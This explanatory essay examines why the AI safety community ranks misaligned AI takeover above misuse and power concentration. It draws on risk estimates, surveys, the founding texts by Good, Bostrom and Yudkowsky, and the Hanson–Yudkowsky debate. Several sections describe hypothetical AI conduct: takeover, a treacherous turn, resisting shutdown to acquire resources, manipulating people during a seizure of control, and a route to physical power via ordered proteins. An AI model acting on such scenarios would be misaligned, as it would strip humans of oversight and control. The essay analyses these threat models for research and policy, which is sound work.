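# Why the AI safety community puts most weight on misaligned takeover: probability, origins, neglectedness and skills

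## What it means to allocate AI risk among causes

AI safety is a field of research and policy on the harm advanced artificial intelligence could do, up to the permanent loss of humanity's future. Much of the field has worried most that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will gain lasting control over what happens to humanity. Researchers call such systems misaligned, and the outcome misaligned takeover. Other catastrophes could happen without misalignment. Someone could use an obedient AI to design a biological weapon, or a small group could use one to take power and keep it.

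The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or from rationalist forums such as LessWrong, whose members discuss reasoning and the future of AI. This community has long put more weight on takeover by misaligned AI than on the harm humans might do with AI. The reason may be that takeover is the most likely catastrophe. But the emphasis may also reflect the theory the field began with, the problems outsiders neglected, and people's tendency to work on what they know how to do.

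In April 2023, Paul Christiano published his best guesses about how AI might go wrong. He had led alignment research (the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend) at OpenAI, helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up" its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

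| What goes wrong | Probability | Share of the 46% |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | 33% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% | 15% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 20% |
| Some other irreversible failure, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% | 33% |

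The two kinds of takeover add up to 22%, just under half of the total. Christiano added that only the 15% for systems humans build had much to do with his day job. That 15% is about a third of the total risk he estimated, and no larger than the figure for the assorted dystopias and foolish decisions in the bottom row.

He told readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% to a question one day and 66% another. So it doesn't matter whether takeover makes up 48% or 55% of the total. It is more interesting that a leading alignment researcher assigned about as much risk to other outcomes as to takeover.

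### Takeover, misuse and power concentration

Any such division depends on how the causes are grouped. Christiano's two non-takeover rows total 24%, slightly more than takeover, but takeover is well ahead of either row alone. Most of the argument within the safety community concerns three categories.

*Misaligned takeover* means that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. A takeover counts even if nobody dies. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano describing a world where AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today, and where a person would have as much chance of stopping them as a private citizen has of stopping the US military. In 2023 Christiano expected most humans to die in only about half of the takeovers he had in mind.

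*Misuse* means that people use AI to cause mass harm, without necessarily wanting to rule anyone. *Power concentration* means that a small group of humans uses AI to gain lasting, unchecked power, through a coup or gradually. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one route, in which insiders at AI companies could sell businesses, ministries and armies AI systems that are secretly loyal to those insiders.

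Not everyone separates misuse from power concentration. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk use "misuse" for every existential risk from AI that comes from human decisions rather than autonomous systems, so it covers coups as well as bioweapons. A forecaster using that definition will give a higher estimate of "misuse risk" than one using the narrower definition, even if they agree on how likely each scenario is.

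Some cases are hard to assign to a single cause. Suppose a ruler seizes a country with the help of an AI he believes is loyal, but which is misaligned and waiting for a chance to take control. At the time of the coup, this is power concentration. If the AI later sets the ruler aside, it was a takeover that he unknowingly helped. The case counts as takeover if we classify by who holds control at the end, but as power concentration if we classify by whose decision started events. Misaligned takeover is defined by lasting control, so the case becomes a takeover when the ruler can no longer switch the AI off, which he might not notice. A secretly loyal AI creates the opposite confusion, because it would look misaligned to its users while following some human's instructions.

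In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano said that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He said a person on the street would not know whether the trouble came from AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company doing so. If witnesses could not classify the event as it happened, forecasters classifying it years ahead should not expect to agree within a few percentage points.

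### Probabilities, priorities and budgets

Someone who says that takeover deserves the most weight may mean any of three things. A *probability split* divides the chance of catastrophe among its causes, as Christiano's table does. A *priority ranking* orders problems by how much good further work on each would do. A *resource split* is the actual division of money and people. People easily confuse these, partly because they use the word "focus" for all three.

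Ranking AI risks by priority takes more than probabilities. It also depends on how bad each outcome would be, how far anyone can change it, and how much effort the problem already attracts, a factor based on the economic idea of marginal value. On the question of how bad each outcome would be, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the kind of human who would actually seize power with the kind of AI that would, rather than the average human with the average AI. Someone who concluded that the human would leave the worse future could rank power concentration above AI takeover while thinking it less likely.

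People who agree on how likely each outcome is can still disagree about what to work on, because how much anyone can change an outcome matters just as much. One reader noticed that in Christiano's 2023 numbers, the risk of humanity "going crazy" after the arrival of AI was roughly comparable to the risk of takeover, and suggested that such a neglected problem might be a great opportunity. The reply was that this risk was probably much harder to influence, since it would arrive later, when the world already had an enormous supply of superhuman AI labour.

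In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours places extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and names power-seeking AI takeover as its top-rated problem. The ranking does not show how likely 80,000 Hours thinks either outcome is. 80,000 Hours also notes that some of the dynamics that could let misaligned systems seize power could let the humans who control AI do the same. The two entries are therefore not independent, and some work may count towards both.

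An invented grant-maker shows how far the three quantities can come apart in one head.

| Cause | Her probability of permanent catastrophe | Her priority for the next good proposal | Share of her budget this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 12% (first) | Second | 60% (first) |
| Power concentration | 8% (second) | First | 15% (third) |
| Misuse | 3% (third) | Third | 25% (second) |

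Her views are consistent. She thinks takeover is the most likely catastrophe. She would fund a good proposal on power concentration before anything else because so few people work on it, but good proposals are scarce, so she spends little there. She ranks misuse last in both likelihood and funding priority, but it still takes a quarter of the budget because defences against biological weapons need laboratories and equipment. Someone who saw only her budget might infer that she thinks takeover is four times as likely as power concentration, when she thinks it is one and a half times as likely.

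The probability of takeover also depends on how much effort goes into preventing it. Christiano's 15% estimate for takeover by AI systems that humans build assumed that people would try to prevent it. He said the figure would be more like 50% with no such effort, though he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent scenario. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, gives similar estimates in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity, given how much companies now do about safety. He would say 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

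Christiano and Alexander expect safety work to reduce the risk from 50% to 15% or 20%. A field that did its job well could therefore have most of its people working on a danger that its own forecasts no longer ranked first, and could be right to keep them there. Comparing effort with the remaining probability would make that field look irrational.

### What members of the field have estimated

Public estimates of AI risk rarely separate the causes. The most common one, "p(doom)", is a single number for the chance that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that "doom" covers everything from bad actors with AI-designed weapons to systems beyond human control. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but that figure doesn't show how much of the risk comes from each cause.

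The best attempt to measure the split inside the field is now old. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, plus some who worked independently, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened and say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause, with a sixth option for anything else:

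- "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination.
- Influence-seeking: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humanity permanently loses control once the systems are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
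- War: developments in AI turn a conflict between humans into an existential catastrophe.
- Misuse: one or more actors cause the catastrophe by using AI deliberately, outside such a war.

Three of the five categories are forms of misalignment. Two of these, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals, come from a 2019 essay by Christiano. Power concentration had no category of its own, so a respondent who feared an AI-backed dictatorship had to put it under misuse or "other".

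The median probability for each of the five scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had the highest median, at 20%. The median respondent's total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%. This is more than the sum of the three separate medians, which is at most 37.5%, because medians do not add. For every scenario, a few people gave very high answers, including at least one of 70% or more, and those answers raise a person's total without moving the median for any one scenario.

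So half of the risk came from misalignment, close to the share Christiano would give three years later. That figure should be read with caution, because misalignment made up three of the six options and people tend to spread their answers over whatever options they see. A respondent with no opinion who spread probability evenly would also have given misalignment 50%. Individual answers varied too much for this to fully explain the result, since 64% of respondents gave at least three of the scenarios a probability of 10% or less. But a form with one option for misalignment and three for human abuses of AI might well have produced a different figure.

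The respondents did not have much confidence in their own answers either. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that these respondents might have done so only because they now thought something else would happen first, not because they doubted the scenario's premises.

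All of this predates ChatGPT, and no one seems to have surveyed the safety community on the same question since. Safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 were asked for one overall probability and for their views on where resources should go. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares AI with all other sources of global catastrophe. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in a world of rapid progress and roughly 30% in a world of slow progress. That helps someone choose between AI and pandemics, but not between kinds of AI risk.

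*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, though it covers a much wider group than the AI safety community. It reports a late-2025 Delphi survey of 272 international AI experts on 24 risks, in which panellists answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. For each risk in their own area, panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The average estimates were 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralisation and about 17% for misalignment.

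Misalignment does not lead in these estimates, but they are a poor guide to the division of risk that concerns the safety community. The study could count a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, and either is far short of the end of humanity's prospects. The categories also overlap, since "Dangerous capabilities", which had the highest figure at 21.5%, covers harm through both misuse and misalignment. The interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12% to 25%, which is wide enough to cover the differences between categories.

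The only newer estimates of the split come from individuals, and Alexander's comes closest to a full breakdown. He gives a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AI systems eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, a bioweapon or a nuclear war. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, which brings the total to 44%, and hostile AI systems make up about 45% of that total. His second group also includes partly misaligned AI, so the share for misalignment of all kinds is higher, possibly well over half.

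Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. In 2026, he put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He gave no breakdown of other risks, but he ranked takeover first among the causes of mass death, calling it the main reason he expects massive loss of life in the coming decade.

Christiano has become much more alarmed since 2023. In November 2026 he called the risk of AI systems taking over within three years "high", as Field (2026) reported from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in *'Sock puppets'*. According to Wells, he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. A few days later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he called the danger over the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and higher if developers press ahead without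 precautions that slow them down. By then he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

These warnings are only about takeover, but they still limit how the total risk can be divided among causes. If takeover has a 50% chance, it makes up at least half of the total risk, because the chances of all catastrophes cannot add up to more than 100%. Its share is more than half if there is any chance of things going well. By this reasoning, Christiano's coin-flip estimate, which assumes development at full speed, implies a larger share for takeover than he gave it in 2023. This doesn't show that the field as a whole has changed its mind, because Christiano and Shlegeris have both built their careers around this danger and may not be representative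 of the safety community, let alone of AI researchers in general.

### Explanations on offer

The simplest explanation for the emphasis on takeover is that the people who emphasize it have judged the probabilities, and perhaps the stakes, correctly. If so, informed people with no ties to the founding community should tend to divide the risk among causes in a similar way, and the emphasis should change when the evidence changes.

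Another explanation is that the emphasis on misaligned takeover is what social scientists call path dependent: it persists because of early events and would be different if those events had gone differently. The field's early writers described a single machine that outgrows human control, and people who joined later adopted both the problem and the vocabulary. If this is right, the emphasis could outlast the arguments that first supported it.

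Neglectedness is a reason to prioritize misaligned takeover even if another catastrophe is more likely. Armies, police forces and courts have long worked against terrorists and would-be dictators, while hardly anyone worked on alignment. A small group with a small budget might therefore do the most good by working on alignment, though this argument would weaken as others took up the work.

According to the explanation from skills, the community focuses on misaligned takeover because of who joined it. A field that attracts mathematicians and programmers will have more to offer on how to train a neural network than on how to prevent a coup. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, people do best to take the work for which they give up least, given what others can do. Christiano's remark about his day job fits this explanation. He spent his working life on a third of the danger,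 and he could have done so while fully aware of the rest.

The last explanation is institutional, and it explains how an emphasis persists better than how it starts. Funders support projects they understand, training programmes teach what their teachers know, and newcomers defer to respected figures, who chose their subject years ago.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but they have different implications for what to believe. High probability and neglectedness are reasons to work on takeover. An inherited theory and institutional habits are causes of the emphasis, and would produce it even without good reasons. Skills can be either a reason or a cause. Being a programmer is a good reason to work on alignment, but a poor reason to think takeover is more likely.

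## How the founding texts made takeover the central danger

Most of the theory that early members of the safety community shared came from four works. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 1965 paper. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave a name to a world with one power at the top. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that appeared in 2008. Bostrom then assembled the full case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Put together, the argument runs like this:

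1. Once an AI system is good enough at AI research it can improve itself, and each improvement helps it make the next.
2. It will pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for anyone else to respond. This is a *fast takeoff*.
3. The first system to get there will have a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for complete world domination.
4. It will use that lead to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.
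5. The singleton's goals will then settle humanity's future, and unless someone has solved a hard technical problem in advance, those goals will have no place for us.

The founding texts are more hedged than this summary. Bostrom, for example, called existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and did not treat the explosion as certain.

### From self-improvement to a single power

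Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good was hopeful about this, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1959 report, he had already written that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good therefore raised the worry about alignment along with the theory itself, though he gave it only a few words.

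He did not say how long the explosion would take. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed its speed as a ratio:

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when the easy gains have run out. At first, human researchers supply nearly all the effort. The system then reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, where it begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

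Suppose that after the crossover, effort is *cI*, proportional to the system's intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance stays fixed at *R*. The rate of improvement is then (*c*/*R*)*I*, so intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as the system gets smarter, say as *k*/*I*, the rate becomes (*c*/*k*)*I*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. But if each gain makes the next one harder, so that recalcitrance rises as *kI*, the two *I*s cancel and the system improves at a constant rate, without an explosion.

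The equation therefore clarifies the disagreement but can't settle it. Even steady doubling could be slow or fast. Ten doublings multiply intelligence by about a thousand, which takes a decade at one doubling a year and ten days at one doubling a day. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs, which last decades or centuries, from moderate ones, which last months or years, and fast ones, which last minutes, hours or days. He could not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought an explosive one more likely.

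In *Superintelligence 6*, a LessWrong reading group's discussion of the chapter, one sympathetic participant found Bostrom's case for faster over slower takeoffs weak. Bostrom had pointed to spare computing power and to stores of written knowledge that a new system could absorb at once. The participant replied that AI developers had probably used up both already, and that each could give only one boost anyway. The participant also argued that cheaper hardware helps every software project, so it gives no special reason to expect an explosion in AI. The remaining argument was that optimisation power would rise enormously, first because people would invest heavily in a promising project and then because the system would improve itself.

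Speed matters to the argument because a project with a small lead can finish a fast transition to superintelligence before its competitors begin theirs. If a project is six months ahead of its nearest competitor and the transition takes five days, the competitor is still almost six months from starting its own when the first superintelligence arrives. If the transition takes ten years, the competitor starts when the frontrunner is only a twentieth of the way through. The competitor can then buy, copy or steal what the frontrunner has learned, and governments have years to step in.

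To take over, an AI also has to turn its lead in intelligence into power over the physical world. Yudkowsky thought people doubted this because the word "intelligence" made them picture a professor with a high IQ rather than someone powerful. He wanted them to compare humans with other animals instead. He answered the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that intelligence produced guns. In his sketch of how an AI might gain physical force, it would solve the problem of how proteins fold, order custom proteins from commercial laboratories, and use them to build molecular machines that make more machines. He guessed that this could take a week, which for a mind running a million times faster than ours would be equivalent to more than 19,000 years of thinking. He said that he had imagined the scenario and that a smarter mind might find a better way.

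How the winner uses its power depends on its goals, and *Superintelligence* adds two theses about those goals. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. Consider a system whose only goal is to make weather forecasts as accurate as possible. It has no hostility toward anyone, but it will forecast better if nobody turns it off and if it has more sensors and computers, for which it could use the land and energy that people depend on. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2006 when he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can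 use for something else".

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combines the two theses with the claim that a superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. Together, they support the conclusion of catastrophe. Without the claim about control, the weather forecaster would still be dangerous, but someone would eventually shut it down.

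### Where rival humans drop out

The assumption that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage contributes most to the focus on misalignment. Once an AI has that advantage, armies, police forces, courts, competing companies, terrorists and other AI systems can no longer affect the outcome, so a forecaster of AI catastrophe no longer has to consider them. Yudkowsky called this a first-mover effect, meaning that the future of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. His example was humans and chimpanzees, which are close evolutionary relatives. Humans ended up with all the technology because our ancestors crossed that threshold slightly earlier.

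The step also narrows what counts as useful work. Yudkowsky distinguished strategies that a single group can carry out from those that need a majority to cooperate and those that need everyone to. A political movement to regulate AI needs a majority, takes decades and usually fails. If the first mover decides everything, though, someone only has to build a friendly AI once, before anybody builds an unfriendly one. That is an extremely difficult research problem, but a small team could in principle solve it. Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that people who expect a slower takeoff should worry less about getting every technical detail right beforehand and more about the capacity to steer governments and companies.

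Yudkowsky called sharp jumps in intelligence the dominant probability, but he also gave a reason to prepare for them that did not depend on this. A plan designed for slow-growing AI fails catastrophically if there is a first mover, whereas technical work done for the sudden case would still be useful if AI grew slowly. This is an argument about priorities rather than probabilities, so someone who thought a sudden jump had only a 20% chance could accept it. A newcomer could easily mistake the resulting research agenda for a forecast.

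Still, a decisive strategic advantage removes only the rivals of whoever controls the first superintelligence, and the people who built the system stay in control if it obeys them. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the *Situational Awareness* essays, starts from the same premise, that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who do not, and concludes that the United States must build it before its adversaries do. The conclusion that the danger is the machine itself also requires the premise that its makers will fail to give it the goals they intend. The founding texts present the arguments about speed and goals together so often that it is easy to overlook how much each contributes.

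### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the argument's assumption about how fast an AI would improve itself. He and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden burst of self-improvement.

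Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which proposes to improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve the set again, keep nearly all the gains to itself, and emerge only when it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that tools have always helped improve other tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

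Hanson then offered a real candidate, the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand professionals. Engelbart had seen earlier than almost anyone what computers, the most powerful invention of his century, could do, and he had a skilled team working on this kind of loop. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

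Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had left out the part that mattered, which was improving the brains that made the discoveries. The mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers smarter, but an AI could redesign its own mind. Yudkowsky's precedent was the evolution of the human brain, which let one species take over. Each man had picked the past event that best suited his view. Hanson's example of Engelbart shows that a head start with self-improving tools doesn't guarantee a takeover, but it doesn't show what happens when the tools can do the research themselves. Yudkowsky's example concerns a new kind of mind, but humans took far longer than a week to become dominant, and chimpanzees could not learn from what humans wrote down.

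Hanson emphasized this last difference. He argued that competitors' results spread further apart when success depends on a few crucial design choices and when winning once makes it easier to win again. They stay closer together when information leaks, when firms share standards and when they buy from one another. Farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier transitions, mainly, he thought, because information leaked. Yudkowsky accepted all these factors and added several others, including how differently the competitors are designed and how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought these two, together with cumulative advantage, explained why brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

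Hanson also suspected that futurists were attracted to self-sufficiency. They imagined space colonies, factories and AI systems that could do without the rest of the economy, much as our ancestors lived in small independent tribes. In practice every group depends on advances made elsewhere, and small groups do far better when they trade. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does its hard calculations on its own chips instead of sending them to distant specialists, though he admitted that this proved nothing.

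Hanson began the summary of his objections with speed. Yudkowsky seemed to expect an AI to go from much stupider than humans to much smarter in less than a week, with its abilities doubling in perhaps an hour. That was far out of line with earlier growth rates and with what most AI researchers had told Hanson. He also doubted that a single scale of "smarts" could capture what different AI systems can do, and he asked whether an AI's creators might slow its growth near human level to examine its goals. But he agreed that if such an AI were possible and nobody could stop others from trying to build one, the only reasonable strategy was to build a friendly one first.

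Hanson thought a single system was unlikely to get far enough ahead for its kindness to decide everything, though he did not think powerful AI would be naturally kind. Paul Christiano took a similar position in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post for the reading group. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would probably give someone a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if they surprised the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. He expected that a firm with an economically dominant AI would be more likely to lose its assets to someone with an army than to steal everyone else's.

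Yudkowsky did not regard his side as settled either. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he described the returns a mind gets from investing in its own intelligence as an open problem. By then the Singularity Institute was built around the subject. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, so a person who found Hanson more convincing had little reason to apply for a job there.

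### How much the takeover share depends on speed

A made-up example can show how doubts like Hanson's change a forecast. A forecaster thinks that if there is a fast takeoff, misaligned AI has a 40% chance of taking over, and humans with AI have a 5% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe. If there is no fast takeoff, she lowers the chance of AI takeover to 10%, because people have time to notice and fix problems, but raises the chance of a human-caused catastrophe to 15%, because there is also more time for coups, wars and terrorism. Her overall estimate for each danger is an average of the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks a fast takeoff is.

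| Probability of a fast takeoff | Misaligned takeover | Catastrophe caused by humans | Takeover's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 34% | 7% | 83% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 71% |
| 20% | 16% | 13% | 55% |
| 0% | 10% | 15% | 40% |

At 80%, she would reasonably treat everything except misalignment as a side issue. Takeover remains the larger danger until the probability of a fast takeoff falls to 12.5%, where the two dangers are equal. Losing confidence in a sudden jump therefore greatly reduces takeover's lead but need not reverse the ranking. If she had put takeover at 30% without a fast takeoff, it would still make up two thirds of the total in the bottom row. Later writers argued that takeover could indeed happen without any sudden jump.

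In her fast case, she puts the risk of people imposing a permanent catastrophe at 5%. If AI takes over in 40% of fast takeoffs, then in the other 60% somebody has a superintelligence that does what it should and a decisive lead over the rest of humanity. Her 5% therefore implies that only one in twelve of these people would use it to impose such a catastrophe. Nothing in the theory of takeoff supports that much trust. If a quarter of them would, the human figure rises to 15%, and takeover's share of the risk in a fast takeoff falls from 89% to 73%.

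### Human rulers in the founding texts

The founders did consider that people might use AI to take over. Bostrom gave a world dictatorship as an example of a singleton, alongside a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine. He described a state, an elite group or an individual who gains a decisive technological advantage, "such as superintelligence", and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or take enormous amounts of resources. He explained that this could be worse than ordinary tyranny because a bad singleton has no outside world to correct it and might last forever with good enough surveillance and mind control. When a single country goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its refugees or show its people a better example.

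Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, raised the same danger in 2008. He was discussing software copies of human brains, and he doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave such a technology in private hands. He wrote that a state with a lead in making the copies could fill their population with nationalists or ideologues who watched each other, and could then disarm the world's dictatorships. He argued that copies controllable enough to keep ordinary investors rich would also be controllable enough to create a global singleton. The 2008 volume that contained Yudkowsky's chapter also had a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the risk of lasting totalitarianism.

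Yudkowsky also thought about human cruelty, but it led him to fear a future without a singleton. His post *Singletons Rule OK* describes such a future as abhorrent because powerful agents would waste the universe's resources on defence, and a single sadist could own a vast population of captive minds that nobody could rescue. In his view, preventing this required rules that held everywhere. A commenter replied that any government with absolute power terrified him absolutely, and that sooner or later a tyrant would seize control of it. The person who answered him said that Lord Acton's saying about power corrupting applies to humans, and that a properly designed AI would not have the human tendency to corruption, but conceded that trusting the humans who set it up was "not simple". The discussion then moved on to other things.

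Bostrom was more systematic in *Superintelligence*, and his treatment partly explains the neglect. He distinguished two versions of what economists call a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests rather than their own. The sponsors of an AI project have this problem with the people they hire, and the project has it with the AI. Bostrom observed that organisations have long experience with disloyal staff, whereas nobody had ever managed a superintelligence, and he spent far more of the book on the AI problem. He proposed that developers adopt the principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, but he wrote much less about how to hold them to it.

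He also thought humans would be less inclined to use a decisive advantage if they got one. A commenter under Grace's post illustrated this with the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. The American government would probably have declined an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, while an AI indifferent to risk might have accepted it. This is a fair reason to expect fewer human takeovers than machine ones, given equal opportunities, but it applies less to a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, who might face very little risk.

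Yudkowsky paid less attention to human ambition for a different reason. He thought it would fail. He told Hanson that some AI projects were run by dabblers who simply planned to build in "Libertarianism!" or "Social democracy!" or whatever else their founder fancied. He thought any project at that level of competence would destroy the world whatever its politics. He added in brackets that building in the founder's politics would be a bad idea even if it worked, "but that's a separate issue". On this view, a would-be dictator must first solve the alignment problem. Someone who thinks 95% of projects would fail to solve it can assign at most a 5% probability to all the bad things a successful project might do.

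There may also have been a diplomatic reason not to dwell on which AI developers would make the worst rulers, since doing so could inflame a race that people were trying to calm. Hanson had warned that calling a technology winner-take-all could start such a race, and that an AI project which announced plans to take over the world might provoke serious conflict. Yudkowsky answered that he had gone to great lengths to reduce conflict over whose AI to build. He proposed that the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and he hoped that altruistic projects with different politics could all accept this.

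Of these reasons, the belief that alignment is extremely hard had the most influence on the probabilities, and it is also the one that the community's own success would weaken most. If research cut the chance of misalignment in a fast takeoff from 40% to 10%, and one in twelve people in control of an obedient superintelligence abused it, the risk of abuse would rise from 5% to 7.5% because the superintelligence would be more likely to obey.

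## What remained of the case without a sudden jump in AI ability

By the end of the 2010s, many people who feared misaligned AI no longer based that fear on a sudden jump in ability. While at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, Tom Adamczewski traced the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He found three features in Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence*: the danger comes from failing to align AI, ability rises through a *discontinuity* (a jump far above the earlier trend), and existential catastrophe is a likely result. Later writers had dropped one or more of these, and mostly argued in less detail than Bostrom.

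According to Adamczewski, three of the book's conclusions depend on the discontinuity:

- One AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If ability climbs gradually, the leading system's closest rivals are nearly as capable as it is.
- People could not solve alignment by trial and error. With gradual progress, weaker systems with similar faults would come first, and engineers could study them.
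- There is likely to be a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it can win. With gradual progress, some systems would presumably try this too early and get caught.

Misaligned takeover doesn't strictly require a sudden jump in AI ability. A single AI system would have to be far ahead of every other system to rule the world, but humans could lose control if AI systems as a group were far ahead of humans, even if no company ever led the others. Christiano and Katja Grace, who studies long-run trends in AI, argued along these lines that alignment would be a problem even without a discontinuity. Other writers focused on problems other than alignment. They worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away human values. Adamczewski thought these dangers could also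 arise without a discontinuity, but that they were rarely existential in scale.

He wanted people in the field to say which argument actually motivated them. One reader thought he had missed a common position, that a jump is unlikely but dangerous enough to prepare for. People who hold that view have kept their original argument and are following the advice Yudkowsky gave in 2006.

### Losing control gradually

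Christiano took over Hanson's side of the takeoff debate with his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that the world will get very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI, so the most dangerous systems will arrive in an economy that AI has already transformed. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Like Yudkowsky, people who expected a jump often pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. Christiano answered that evolution had hardly been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to invent things, so large gains were available once it began selecting for that ability. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they will probably make the easy gains along the way.

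AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, reports that Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy grows by roughly 3% a year and so doubles in a little over twenty years. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen, and Bostrom would have called it moderate.

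*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contains two stories about how humanity could lose control without a sudden jump in AI ability. They became the easy-to-measure and influence-seeking scenarios in the survey by Clarke and colleagues.

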